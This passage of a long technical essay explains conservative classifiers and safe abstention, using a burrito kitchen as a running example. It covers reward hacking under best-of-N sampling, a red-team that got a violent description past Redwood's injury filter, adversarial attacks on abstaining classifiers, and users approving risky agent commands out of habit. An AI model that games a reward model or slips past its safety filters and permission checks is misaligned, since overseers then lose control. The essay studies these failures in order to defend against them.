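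This would also happen in a kitchen whose classifier had learned to judge freshness by the foil wrapping. It would be very confident that stale burritos in foil were fresh, so raising the cut-off would remove other burritos first. Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved accuracy for every group when they first trained the classifier to be about equally accurate across groups. That training requires knowing each example's group.

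O'Neill and Costello (2026) argue in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* that confidence thresholds abstain most often on small subgroups. They grouped people with identical recorded characteristics in a standard dataset for predicting income, and found that 37% of non-white people were in groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a judge who receives a model's advice only when the model is confident. The judge may receive advice less often in cases involving women and people from racialised communities, and whether this harms them depends on how well the judge decides alone.

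Abstention rates can be similar across some groupings and differ across others. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict whether students will answer mathematics questions correctly. When the overall abstention rate was 20%, the rates by gender were 19–22%. The rates by school year were 15–18% for younger students and 22–29% for older ones, probably because older students get harder questions.

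Designers can set a separate cut-off for each group, but they usually have to choose which measure to equalise across groups. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) holds every group to the same error limit and acknowledges that groups with high error rates then get fewer answers. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) also withholds predictions that seem unfair. In a test on income prediction, this cut the largest gap between groups' rates of missed positives from 40 percentage points to 20.

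For safety, the kitchen should hold every kind of burrito to the same error limit, even though customers who order unusual ones will wait for the cook more often. To guarantee that limit, the kitchen needs enough data for each kind. If 5% of accepted burritos are vegetarian, it needs a random sample of about 60,000 accepted burritos to get 3,000 vegetarian ones.

### Averages that hide the strict end

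Researchers often summarise a risk–coverage curve by the area under it, which is the average selective risk over all coverages. A classifier can do well on this measure and still fail a strict target. Suppose two classifiers each sort 10,000 burritos, of which 1,000 are unsafe:

- Classifier A gives its ten highest scores to unsafe burritos and its 990 lowest scores to the other unsafe ones.
- Classifier B puts only safe burritos in its top half and mixes all the unsafe ones evenly into its bottom half.

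Classifier A has a higher AUROC than classifier B (0.99 versus 0.78) and a lower average selective risk (1.3% versus 3.1%). But A can't meet a target of 0.1% at any coverage, because its false share is never below 10/9,010, or 0.11%. B meets the target at 50% coverage.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticises the usual area because a few errors with high confidence can dominate it. It proposes AUGRC, which averages the share of all inputs that the classifier accepts wrongly. This may suit a general comparison of methods, but errors with high confidence are the ones a conservative classifier most needs to avoid. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) shows that, for methods with the same accuracy before abstention, AUGRC always gives the same ranking as AUROC. It would therefore add no information about the strict end. *Not Just How Much,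 But Where* (2026) notes that accuracy can also mislead when one class is rare, because a classifier that defers every case of that class can have high accuracy but poor safety.

It is better to report the error rate at the coverage the kitchen plans to use, along with the number of test items. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports error rates at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% as well as the area. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures the average gap between target and actual error rates. This measure is closer to what the kitchen needs, but it gives equal weight to being too strict and being too loose.

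### Signs of a badly set threshold

The kitchen can detect a threshold that is too loose by testing a random sample of the burritos it accepts. Suppose the target is for 0.1% of accepted burritos to be unsafe, but the true share is 1%. If the kitchen tests 300 accepted burritos, it has an 80% chance of finding at least two unsafe ones, compared with about 4% if the classifier were meeting its target. A kitchen that repeats this test every day will eventually get a false alarm, even if the classifier meets its target. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) also uses random samples from successive periods, but its bound on selective risk remains valid however often one checks it.

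The average can look fine even when the threshold is wrong, so the kitchen should also test burritos scoring close to the cut-off. Under Chow's rule with penalties of 1,000 and 1, about one in 1,000 of these should be unsafe. If 5,000 burritos just below the cut-off include no unsafe ones, the threshold is almost certainly too strict, and the cook is spending time on burritos the kitchen could have accepted.

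If raising the cut-off increases the share of accepted examples that are false, the problem is the score. Doku found this with film recommendations when the test data came from a later period than the training data. The score was based on the number of past observations, and raising the cut-off lowered accuracy as often as abstaining at random did. Scores based on ensemble disagreement or on how recent the data were did better but did not remove the problem. A kitchen that trusted recipes because it had cooked them many times could have the same problem after changing suppliers, since its records would describe the old ingredients.

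A sudden change in the acceptance rate is also a warning. In the base-rate example, the classifier accepts about 40% of candidates when half of them are safe, and about 2% when only 1% are safe. More than half of the burritos it accepts are unsafe in the second case, though the kitchen might take the lower acceptance rate to mean that the classifier has become more cautious.

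## What happens when a system searches for inputs the classifier accepts

A certified error rate applies to candidates that resemble the labelled sample. A planner searching for burritos that the classifier accepts picks candidates by their scores, so it encounters the classifier's mistakes much more often than random sampling would.

### How search makes rare errors likely

Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 is an unsafe burrito that scores higher than any safe one. A kitchen that cooks a random candidate has a 0.01% chance of making such a burrito. If a planner generates N candidates and cooks the one with the highest score, it makes an unsafe burrito whenever the N candidates include at least one. The probability of this is

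1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N

| Candidates examined | Chance of cooking an unsafe burrito |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

To keep the chance below 1% while the planner examines 100,000 candidates, the share of these burritos has to be below about one in ten million. By the 3/n rule from the last section, showing this would take about 30 million test candidates without an error.

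The calculation assumes that the unsafe burrito has the highest score. If it barely passes the threshold and thousands of safe burritos score higher, a planner that maximises the score will rarely choose it. A planner that looks for the cheapest accepted burrito might still choose it, because unsafe ingredients are often cheap. The classifier's worst errors are therefore the unsafe inputs it accepts that also rank high on whatever the planner is optimising.

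A planner that stops at the first accepted candidate puts much less pressure on the classifier. If the classifier accepts half of all candidates, the risk stays at about one in 5,000, however many candidates the planner could have examined. One of Taylor and colleagues' eight problems, mild optimization, is to design systems that stop once they have achieved a goal fairly well. They noted that many AI systems of the time were mild only because they lacked the resources to search harder.

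A planner can also search without sampling, by starting from an ordinary recipe, making many small changes and keeping each one that raises the score. This can lead to burritos that no random sample of realistic size would contain, so testing the classifier on sampled burritos gives almost no information about how it judges these. Once the planner finds one that the classifier misjudges, it can cook that burrito every day, like the adversary who orders 10,000 copies of a single misjudged burrito.

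Developers of language models face the same problem with reward models, networks that score responses and are usually trained on people's preferences. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. When the chosen responses exploit mistakes in the reward model, researchers call it reward hacking.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses how a small average error can hide a large mistake. A response with probability 3/N has a better than 95% chance of appearing among N samples. If the reward model's average squared error is ε² and the whole error falls on that response, the model can overrate it by as much as

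ε·√(N/3)

With scores from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.1 for 300 samples and 0.58 for 10,000. The average error is the same in both cases, but the larger search can find a much larger error.

### Adversarial training

The kitchen could use adversarial training, which means searching for false acceptances before the planner does, labelling them correctly and adding them to the training set. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this method on fiction. Their system had to add one sentence, in which no character was injured, to a three-sentence story excerpt. A language model proposed sentences, and a classifier rejected those it classified as describing an injury.

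The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled snippets. To make it conservative, they treated snippets that the labellers were unsure about as injurious. They then attacked it in three rounds, training a new classifier on the results each time:

1. Contractors wrote injurious snippets to which the classifier gave less than a 5% chance of being injurious.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased these snippets, and the researchers kept the versions that still fooled the classifier.
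3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

The final system accepted a sentence only if the estimated chance of injury was below about 0.2%. Such a strict threshold was practical because the language model could always propose another sentence. Raters liked the filtered sentences about as much as unfiltered ones.

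| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injurious snippets missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training doubled the work an attacker had to do, but one person could still find a failure in under half an hour. The later failures also tended to be less serious, with more implied injuries and fewer direct ones, although this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten snippets per classifier. The sampled test is little help in comparing the classifiers, because two misses are too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

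Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* later concluded that the classifier was not adversarially robust and that the original announcement had been too positive. After publishing the paper, one of the researchers took about 40 minutes with the tool to write an explicit description of a violent death that passed even the strict threshold. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious.

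The classifier had also learned little from the attacks. At an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it classified more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted snippets as harmless, although most were injurious. Redwood Research suspected that much of the measured improvement came from recognising telltale signs of these particular attacks. Contractors had mostly submitted borderline cases, so the classifier was trained on few of the worst ones.

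The team thought that larger models, more frequent retraining and training on the most serious failures might have worked better, so the project is fairly weak evidence against adversarial training in general. But it shows that a classifier can miss only two of 2,447 sampled cases and still fail when someone spends 40 minutes looking for a mistake.

### Learning to abstain under attack

A classifier can defend against an adversarial input by abstaining, even if it cannot label the input correctly. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) trained image classifiers to do this in *Playing it Safe*. Their attacks could change each colour value in a photograph by up to 3% of its range. An attack succeeded only if the classifier gave the altered photograph a wrong label instead of abstaining.

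Their method, CARL, repeatedly searches for such photographs during training. One version adds a loss for each of them of

−log(p_correct + p_abstain)

where the two terms are the probabilities that the classifier gives to the correct label and to abstaining. The loss is small if either is high. A weight λ determines how much these photographs count compared with ordinary ones. These are the results on the small photographs of CIFAR-10:

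| Weight λ | Ordinary photographs labelled correctly | Abstained | Labelled wrongly | Photographs on which an attack succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 82.1% | 3.7% | 14.2% | 55.2% |
| 1 | 68.1% | 30.0% | 1.8% | 35.8% |
| 2 | 58.2% | 41.3% | 0.5% | 20.1% |
| 4 | 54.3% | 45.3% | 0.4% | 13.9% |

Raising λ reduces both kinds of error, but even in the last row attacks succeed about 35 times as often as the classifier errs on ordinary photographs. The classifier also abstains on nearly half of the ordinary photographs.

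These success rates are lower limits because they depend on how well the attacker searches. Laidlaw and Feizi used six attacks with λ = 1. The best single attack succeeded on 30.1% of photographs, and at least one of the six succeeded on 35.8%, so adding a seventh might raise the total. The same classifier abstained on every image of pure noise. A classifier can therefore reject obviously foreign inputs, as many detectors of unfamiliar inputs do, and still be vulnerable to search.

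### Lowering the scores of inputs that search finds

The methods so far train a classifier on labelled failures. Labels are harder to get when a system designs new objects, because someone has to build and test each one. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) studies systems that must improve on past designs without new tests. The usual approach trains a network on old designs to predict quality, then adjusts a design to raise its predicted quality. This often produces poor designs with high predicted quality.

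A conservative objective model distrusts whatever the search finds:

1. Start from known designs and take 50 small steps, each in the direction that raises the predicted score.
2. Train the network to give the resulting designs lower scores and the known designs higher ones, while still fitting the measured quality of the known designs.
3. Repeat with the updated network. When training ends, run the same kind of search and use what it finds.

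The training loss is

loss = ½·(squared prediction error) + α·(average score of found designs − average score of known designs)

If α is too small, the network still overrates strange designs, but if it is too large, the search cannot move away from the known ones. Raising the scores of known designs prevents the network from underrating everything. No one has to label the designs the search finds, so the method could lower the score of a burrito with detergent in it even if nobody had thought of detergent. It would also lower the scores of some new burritos that are safe.

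Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions and with a large enough α, the network's average score for the designs the search finds is no higher than their true average quality. The network may still overrate individual designs. The guarantee covers only the region that the training search reaches, so they run the final search for the same number of steps. A planner that searches further could leave this region.

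They tested the method on seven tasks, including the design of robots, DNA sequences and superconducting materials. These are the average scores, adjusted so that tasks with different units are comparable:

| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Conservative objective model | 0.985 |
| Ensemble, using the average prediction | 0.852 |
| Ensemble, using the lowest prediction | 0.829 |
| Single ordinary network | 0.750 |

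Scoring each design by an ensemble's lowest prediction is a simple form of pessimism, but search can still find designs for which every member predicts too high a score. On one robot-design task, the best known design scored 0.565. Search with a single network produced designs scoring 0.293, and using the lowest prediction of an ensemble raised this only to 0.479.

However, each method proposed 128 designs per task, and these scores count only the best one. This makes sense for engineers who can build all 128 and keep the best. In a kitchen that serves what the planner proposes, the worst proposals matter too, and these scores don't measure them. A method could score 0.985 even if many of its designs were bad.

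### Pessimistic reward models

For language models, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes two common defences against reward hacking. One uses an ensemble of reward models, and the other penalises the language model for drifting away from a reference model, as measured by KL divergence. Both help, but the penalty also restricts what the language model can learn.

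Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make the reward model itself more cautious. Their method, PET, lets the current reward model choose the best of 64 responses and then trains it to minimise

(average score of chosen responses − average score of reference responses) + β·(error on people's preferences)

The first part lowers the scores of whatever the search finds, much as a conservative objective model does. The second part keeps the reward model from lowering them so far that it contradicts the preference data.

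The researchers trained a model with one billion parameters to summarise text. Another language model then compared its summaries with ones written by people. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won:

| Reward model | With a penalty for drift | Without the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, optimising the ordinary reward ruined the summaries, while optimising the pessimistic one did not. The model trained on the pessimistic reward drifted about ten times as far from the reference model as it did with the penalty, so a large departure isn't always harmful. But its win rate of 40.8% was hardly better than the 40.2% that the ordinary reward achieved with the penalty. Pessimism helped more in best-of-64 sampling, where it raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%.

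The judge is a weak point of this experiment, because a bad summary that both the reward model and the judge scored highly would count as a success. The researchers also tested a task where the judge's scores were correct by definition, and PET still beat the other methods. PET's theoretical guarantee assumes that the model can represent the true reward, just as unanimous prediction assumes that its hypothesis class contains the true classifier. The guarantee compares PET only with ways of choosing responses that the training data cover well.

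Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, leave the reward model unchanged and subtract a penalty for unfamiliar responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. It should predict them badly on atypical ones, so the adjusted score is

(reward model's score) − λ·(squared error of the predicted features)

They trained the small network only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then tested the method on new GSM8K problems, on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on reasoning tasks from other fields (BBH-Hard). Each cell gives the highest accuracy for any number of responses up to 512, followed by the accuracy at 512:

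| Test | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On BBH-Hard, the reward model was so misleading that ignoring it and choosing the most familiar response worked best. Combining the reward model's score with familiarity still lost 7.5 percentage points as the search grew. A conservative penalty can therefore be too weak to offset a very misleading score, and the designer may not know this in advance.

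In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. The penalty moved it down to 996th, probably because the answer didn't follow the required format. Yu and colleagues also found that a small network that predicted the features more accurately could be a worse detector, because it predicted them well on atypical responses too. In all these tests, the response was selected from at most 512 that the language model had written in the usual way. A system that could adjust a response to lower the penalty and raise the reward at the same time would be a harder test.

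### Limiting the outputs instead of the classifier

Jessica Taylor's bits of unnaturalness, from *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, limit how far a system can favour any burrito x over its probability b(x) in ordinary cooking. With a limit of k bits, the system's own probability f(x) is at most 2^k·b(x). If c(x) is the cost of burrito x and is never negative, the bound on expected harm follows in one line:

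expected cost for the system = Σ f(x)·c(x) ≤ Σ 2^k·b(x)·c(x) = 2^k × (expected cost of ordinary cooking)

With k = 10, the risk can rise at most 1,024-fold. If ordinary cooking produces an unsafe burrito once in a million times, the system produces one at most about once in 977 times.

The designer can use this to bound a searching system's error rate from the rate measured on sampled burritos. Suppose the cost is 1 for each unsafe burrito that the classifier would accept and 0 for all others. To keep the system's rate of false acceptances below 0.1% with a limit of 10 bits, the rate among ordinary burritos has to be below about one in a million. Showing this requires testing about three million ordinary burritos without a false acceptance, which is demanding but finite.

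Choosing the best of N ordinary burritos uses at most log₂ N bits, because the planner can choose burrito x only if x is among the N, and the chance of that is at most N·b(x). Choosing from 1,024 burritos therefore uses at most 10 bits. In the first example, where one burrito in 10,000 was unsafe and scored highest, the bound on the chance of choosing an unsafe burrito is 10.2%, and the actual chance is 9.7%. Another of Taylor's proposals, the quantilizer, picks at random from the top fraction q of ordinary options, which uses log₂(1/q) bits, or about 10 bits for the top 0.1%.

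The measure can also show that a system's options are dangerous. Taylor imagines a machine that can make only burritos containing harmful nanomachines. If it samples from ordinary burritos but keeps only those it can make, it will certainly make a harmful one. Ordinary cooking would almost never produce such a burrito, so the number of bits would be enormous, and a limit on that number would stop the machine.

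The bound limits expected harm but not lost benefits. Suppose that, through long chains of chance events, half of all ordinary burritos do great good and the other half do equally great harm. A system that could predict which was which could make only the harmful half while using one bit. Its expected harm would be twice that of ordinary cooking, which the bound allows, but it would do none of the good. Taylor raised this problem and suggested limiting how far a system can exploit such chains of events. The problem matters little for a planner that cannot predict them.

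### How bits add up

If the system makes several burritos independently, the probabilities multiply and the bits add:

total bits = k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ

One hundred burritos at 10 bits each use 1,000 bits, and a bound of 2^1,000 times the ordinary harm gives no protection. This matters only for harm that depends on the combination of burritos. If the total harm is the sum of the harm from each burrito, the original bound applies to each one, and the total is at most 1,024 times as high as in ordinary cooking.

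Burritos that are harmless individually can be harmful together, for example if they contain a toxic metal that builds up in the body. Suppose all ordinary burritos contain a harmless trace of cadmium. A system that makes only burritos with more than the median amount uses one bit of selection for each. An ordinary kitchen would serve 100 of these in a row with probability 2^−100, but this system always does. Taylor's own concern was that many burritos might together carry a dangerous message.

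A limit on the total number of bits quickly becomes very tight. With 10 bits for 1,000 burritos, the system has 0.01 bits for each, so it can leave out only about 0.7% of what ordinary cooking would produce. A conservative classifier that withholds 5% of ordinary burritos uses 0.074 bits for each one served, which uses up the 10 bits after about 135 burritos.

Taylor suggested also applying the measure to the process that chooses f. Suppose one ordinary cook in 100 always makes salty burritos. A long series of salty burritos then uses about 6.6 bits in total, because one ordinary cook in 100 would produce it. Counting each burrito separately would make the total grow without limit.

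A tight limit can also stop a system from making even one burrito. If a machine folds tortillas with a precision that human cooks achieve once in a billion times, each burrito uses about 30 bits of the limit, even though the neat fold is harmless. Taylor and colleagues saw a similar difficulty in training a system to make objects that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. A machine without the exact shades of paint on the example screwdrivers would always fail.

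The designer could leave the fold out of the description, so that the fold uses no bits. But if the description also leaves out detergent, the limit no longer protects against detergent. Taylor had no clear way to decide which departures are safe. The designer also has to estimate b from a limited number of examples. If the estimate is 1,000 times too high for some dangerous burrito, the system can use about 10 more bits on it than the limit appears to allow. Accidental properties of the examples, like the raised carbon-14 in the radioactive burritos, become part of b too.

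### Loopholes in the rule for being conservative

On Arbital, Yudkowsky worried that a powerful search would look for loopholes in whatever rule defines "conservative". The basic idea might be simple enough to have no loopholes. But a narrow concept might still contain a few dangerous instances, and a system looking for the most extreme instance might find one of them.

The smallest rectangle around the positive examples illustrates this worry. Suppose it limits ten independent features, and a planner searches for the cheapest burrito inside it. The planner chooses a value near the cheaper limit for each feature, so the burrito is slightly cool, slightly old, slightly low in acid and so on. Each value is common by itself, but if a tenth of ordinary burritos are that close to the limit on each feature, only one in ten billion is that close on all ten. Bacteria might grow in such a burrito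 even though none of the examples was unsafe.

The closure algorithm's guarantee holds only if the true concept is a rectangle, and search leads the planner towards burritos where that assumption is wrong. A limit on unnaturalness would help, because making this kind of burrito every time uses about 33 bits of that limit.

Yudkowsky considered two ways to make conservatism safer. One is to refer unusual instances or steps to a person. The other is to also exclude any instance that is the only conservative one with some special property the search is looking for. If exactly one accepted recipe costs less than a dollar, for example, the kitchen would treat it as suspicious. But every optimum is special in this way, since the cheapest recipe is the only one at its price unless there is a tie. Yudkowsky also noted that any event the system plans is special because the system planned it.

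It is more workable to ask how many ordinary recipes are almost as cheap as the planner's choice. If one in 50 is, the planner can pick one of those at random and use fewer than six bits. If none of a million is, the low price depends on something that ordinary cooking almost never does, and the kitchen has a reason to withhold the burrito even though the classifier accepts it.

The experiments support Yudkowsky's worry to some extent. Attackers found photographs that CARL mislabelled without abstaining, and on BBH-Hard a larger search lowered accuracy despite the penalty for unfamiliar responses. These are failures of learned approximations, and they don't show that every definition of conservatism has loopholes. The bound on expected cost has no loopholes mathematically, but a real system also needs a good estimate of ordinary behaviour, a description that includes the relevant features,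 and a count of bits that covers everything the system makes.

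## Using the classifier to decide whether to act

A kitchen can turn acceptance by its classifier into permission to act:

1. The planner proposes an action, such as serving a particular burrito.
2. The classifier judges the action before anyone carries it out.
3. If the classifier accepts the action, the kitchen carries it out.
4. Otherwise, the kitchen uses its fallback.

This gate needs more than a low rate of false acceptances to be safe. The fallback must also be harmless and available whenever the classifier might not accept. Every action that could do harm must go through the gate, and the classifier must judge the action that the kitchen will really take. If someone adds salsa after the check, the classifier has not judged the final burrito. The planner must also have no way to alter the classifier, its records or the cook's answers.

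A kitchen can usually meet the fallback condition, because withholding a burrito won't poison anyone. But the designer still has to consider each step where the kitchen might stop. If it turns off the grill while the chicken is half cooked, bacteria can multiply in the warm meat, so the fallback at that step should be to throw the chicken away.

### When stopping is dangerous

A car in moving traffic may have no harmless fallback. Suppose that driving on has a 0.2% chance of causing a crash and stopping in the lane has a 0.5% chance. A gate that forbids any action with a risk above 0.1% would stop the car and make a crash 2.5 times as likely. The gate should compare the action's risk with the fallback's, as Chow's rule does if the penalty for deferring includes the harm from stopping.

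On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes fall back on requesting a confirmation check first. They crossed about 7,000 dark signals successfully, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), but the trade news site Smart Cities Dive reported that the requests overwhelmed Waymo's ability to respond.

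*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, pointed out that some blocked other Waymo cars. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, and planned an update to make the cars more decisive at dark junctions.

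Asking for help can work for one car but fail for a fleet, because a single event can make every car ask at once. The same could happen in the kitchen. Suppose it makes 200 burritos an hour and the cook can inspect 20. If the classifier abstains on 5% of the burritos, the cook has only 10 an hour to inspect. But if a change of supplier makes the classifier abstain on every burrito, the queue grows by 180 an hour, and the burritos get older while they wait.

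### Conservative plans and unusual steps

The kitchen can also apply a conservative concept to how it makes a burrito. On Arbital, Yudkowsky calls this conservative planning. A conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them instead of building tiny machines to assemble a burrito, because cooking is closer to how people usually make burritos and to plans they have approved before. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI watches people run around in a computer game and then has to move a box across a room, and its conservative plan is to stay on the ground even if it can fly.

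Using the classifier to decide whether to act can provide protection when another safeguard fails. Suppose a rule limiting side effects has a loophole, and a powerful system plans to turn all the matter it can reach into pink cars. Taking stars apart for materials is a very unusual step, so a conservative planner wouldn't do it automatically.

Ordinary methods can still be harmful. Yudkowsky notes that a conservative planner with the goal of producing smiles might give people existing drugs like heroin. A plan can be dangerous even when each of its steps is ordinary. Thawing chicken, taking a two-hour break and refreezing it are all common in kitchens, but they shouldn't happen in that order. The classifier therefore has to judge whole plans as well as single steps.

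A planner can either look for a plan without unusual steps or flag the unusual steps for a person to check. Flagging is useful when an unusual plan is better in some important way, for example if the tiny machines would have fewer side effects than any other method. But it can cause many interruptions. If a plan has 50 steps and each passes 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that the whole plan passes without interruption is

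0.98^50 ≈ 36%

For 95% of such plans to pass, each step would have to pass about 99.9% of the time. The share that passes also depends on how the flags are distributed across plans. If they all fell in the same few plans, up to 98% could pass, but if every plan had exactly one flag, none would.

People also become less careful when a system asks them too often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask for permission before it acts. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own code. Still, asking a person is a poor fallback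 if that person approves requests by habit.

### Steering towards clear cases

A conservative classifier leaves many cases undecided, but a planner may not need answers about them. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Implications of automated ontology identification* argued this using the example of a system that has to keep a diamond safe. People might disagree about whether a diamond taken apart molecule by molecule and reassembled is still the same diamond. The classifier can label that case ambiguous, and the planner can choose a plan that clearly keeps the diamond safe. Another participant had asked how safety could be guaranteed without a true boundary for the concept, and the commenter replied that there doesn't have to be a true answer in every case.

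The argument is persuasive as long as the planner has some clearly acceptable options. A cook doesn't need to know whether a mirror-imaged burrito is safe if they can make an ordinary one. The planner can also act early to keep such options available, for instance by storing bottled water in case the tap water becomes unsafe.

A conservative classifier gives much weaker protection when every available plan is unusual. Suppose a kitchen's planner usually has 500 safe plans that the classifier accepts and one unsafe plan that it accepts by mistake. If the planner picks an accepted plan at random, it picks the unsafe one about 0.2% of the time. Then a flood contaminates the tap water, and the classifier correctly stops accepting the 500 safe plans because they all use it. If the unsafe plan doesn't use tap water, it may now be the only accepted plan, in which case the planner will choose it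 every time. The kitchen could guard against this by closing whenever very few plans pass.

That works only because closing is harmless. A car at a dark junction has to cross, wait or reverse, and all three might be unusual. If the classifier rejects all three, it doesn't show which is least dangerous. The car also needs an estimate of how bad each option could be, including the fallback, and several formal methods try to provide one.

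### Inverse reward design

Designers often specify a robot's goal with a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat this formula as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. They assume that designers tend to write formulas that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind:

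P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the resulting behaviour in training)

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. If two possible rewards would lead to the same behaviour in training, the written reward function does not help tell them apart.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Lavaland test, a robot has to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass. The training map contains only dirt, grass and the target, but the test map also contains lava. The designer never considered lava, so its true value could be almost anything. Suppose that values of −10, 0 and +10 are equally likely. The average is zero, so a robot that maximises average reward would cross the lava to save time. Their robot maximises its reward under the worst plausible reward function, so it goes around.

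The method worked well both when the robot had a lava sensor that the designer had ignored and when it had only 50 raw measurements for each square. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. Inferring the possible rewards from these labels instead of the raw measurements made it harder to find a reward that explained the training behaviour and to recognise what remained uncertain. A robot that took the written reward literally also did worse, because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target.

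Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because a reward is only high or low compared with something else. If the designer sets the starting position's value to zero under every possible reward function, the robot tends to stay there when it is very uncertain. The reference point then acts as a fallback, so it should be harmless. In the researchers' tests, comparing each option with the average conditions in training worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

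Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important. The method also requires that the candidate rewards include the true reward or something close to it.

### Pessimism with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply worst-case planning to uncertainty about how the whole world works. Their agent considers many world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow from its actions. It can also let a mentor act in its place. At each step, the agent does the following:

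1. Rank the world-models by probability and keep the most probable ones until they cover a share β of the total.
2. Find the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst case among these models.
3. Draw one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimate how well the mentor would do.
4. Defer to the mentor if this estimate exceeds the worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case reward is zero. Otherwise, follow the chosen policy.

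Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event E that has not happened before. The probability that it respects this precedent for its whole lifetime is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The product c·w is the prior of a second model, which is identical until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as E hasn't happened, no evidence can distinguish the two models. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the second model, so any action that would cause E has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then chooses another action or defers to the mentor.

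For example, E could be serving a burrito with detergent in it. Nobody has to think of detergent in advance, which is what Yudkowsky wanted from conservatism. But β may have to be extremely close to 1. If w is 1% and c is 1/1,000, a 95% guarantee requires β to be at least 99.99995%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, which could considerably raise the probability of the true model.

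The theorem applies equally to harmless new events, so the agent might also refuse to use an unfamiliar cheese until the mentor has used it. Its protection against an event ends once the event has happened. If the cook has ever served an undercooked burrito, the theorem no longer prevents the agent from serving one. The theorem also gives little protection against events that take a very long description, because the corresponding models may have tiny priors. This limit keeps the agent from rejecting every action just because no one has performed exactly that action before.

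Cohen and Hutter also prove that in the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor and the chance that it defers goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two familiar actions and one earns twice as much reward, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

These results assume that the true world-model and the mentor's policy are among the candidates, and that real rewards always stay above some positive minimum. They give no limit on how long the agent takes to learn. The calculations are also intractable unless the set of models is very simple, so the work mainly shows that a strongly pessimistic agent can still become useful.

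### Asking for help on unfamiliar inputs

Most learning methods are designed to reduce the average number of mistakes, which isn't enough if a single mistake can be catastrophic. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step and compare the product with what a mentor would achieve.

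The problem is provably impossible to solve in general. An agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of inputs is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the inputs into so many regions that the agent never asks the mentor about most of them. What the agent learns in one region doesn't help it in the others, so it has to guess, and the small risks from many guesses add up to a near-certain catastrophe.

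Their solution depends on an assumption called local generalization. If the mentor's action for one input is a safe choice there, it must be nearly as good as the right choice for a similar input:

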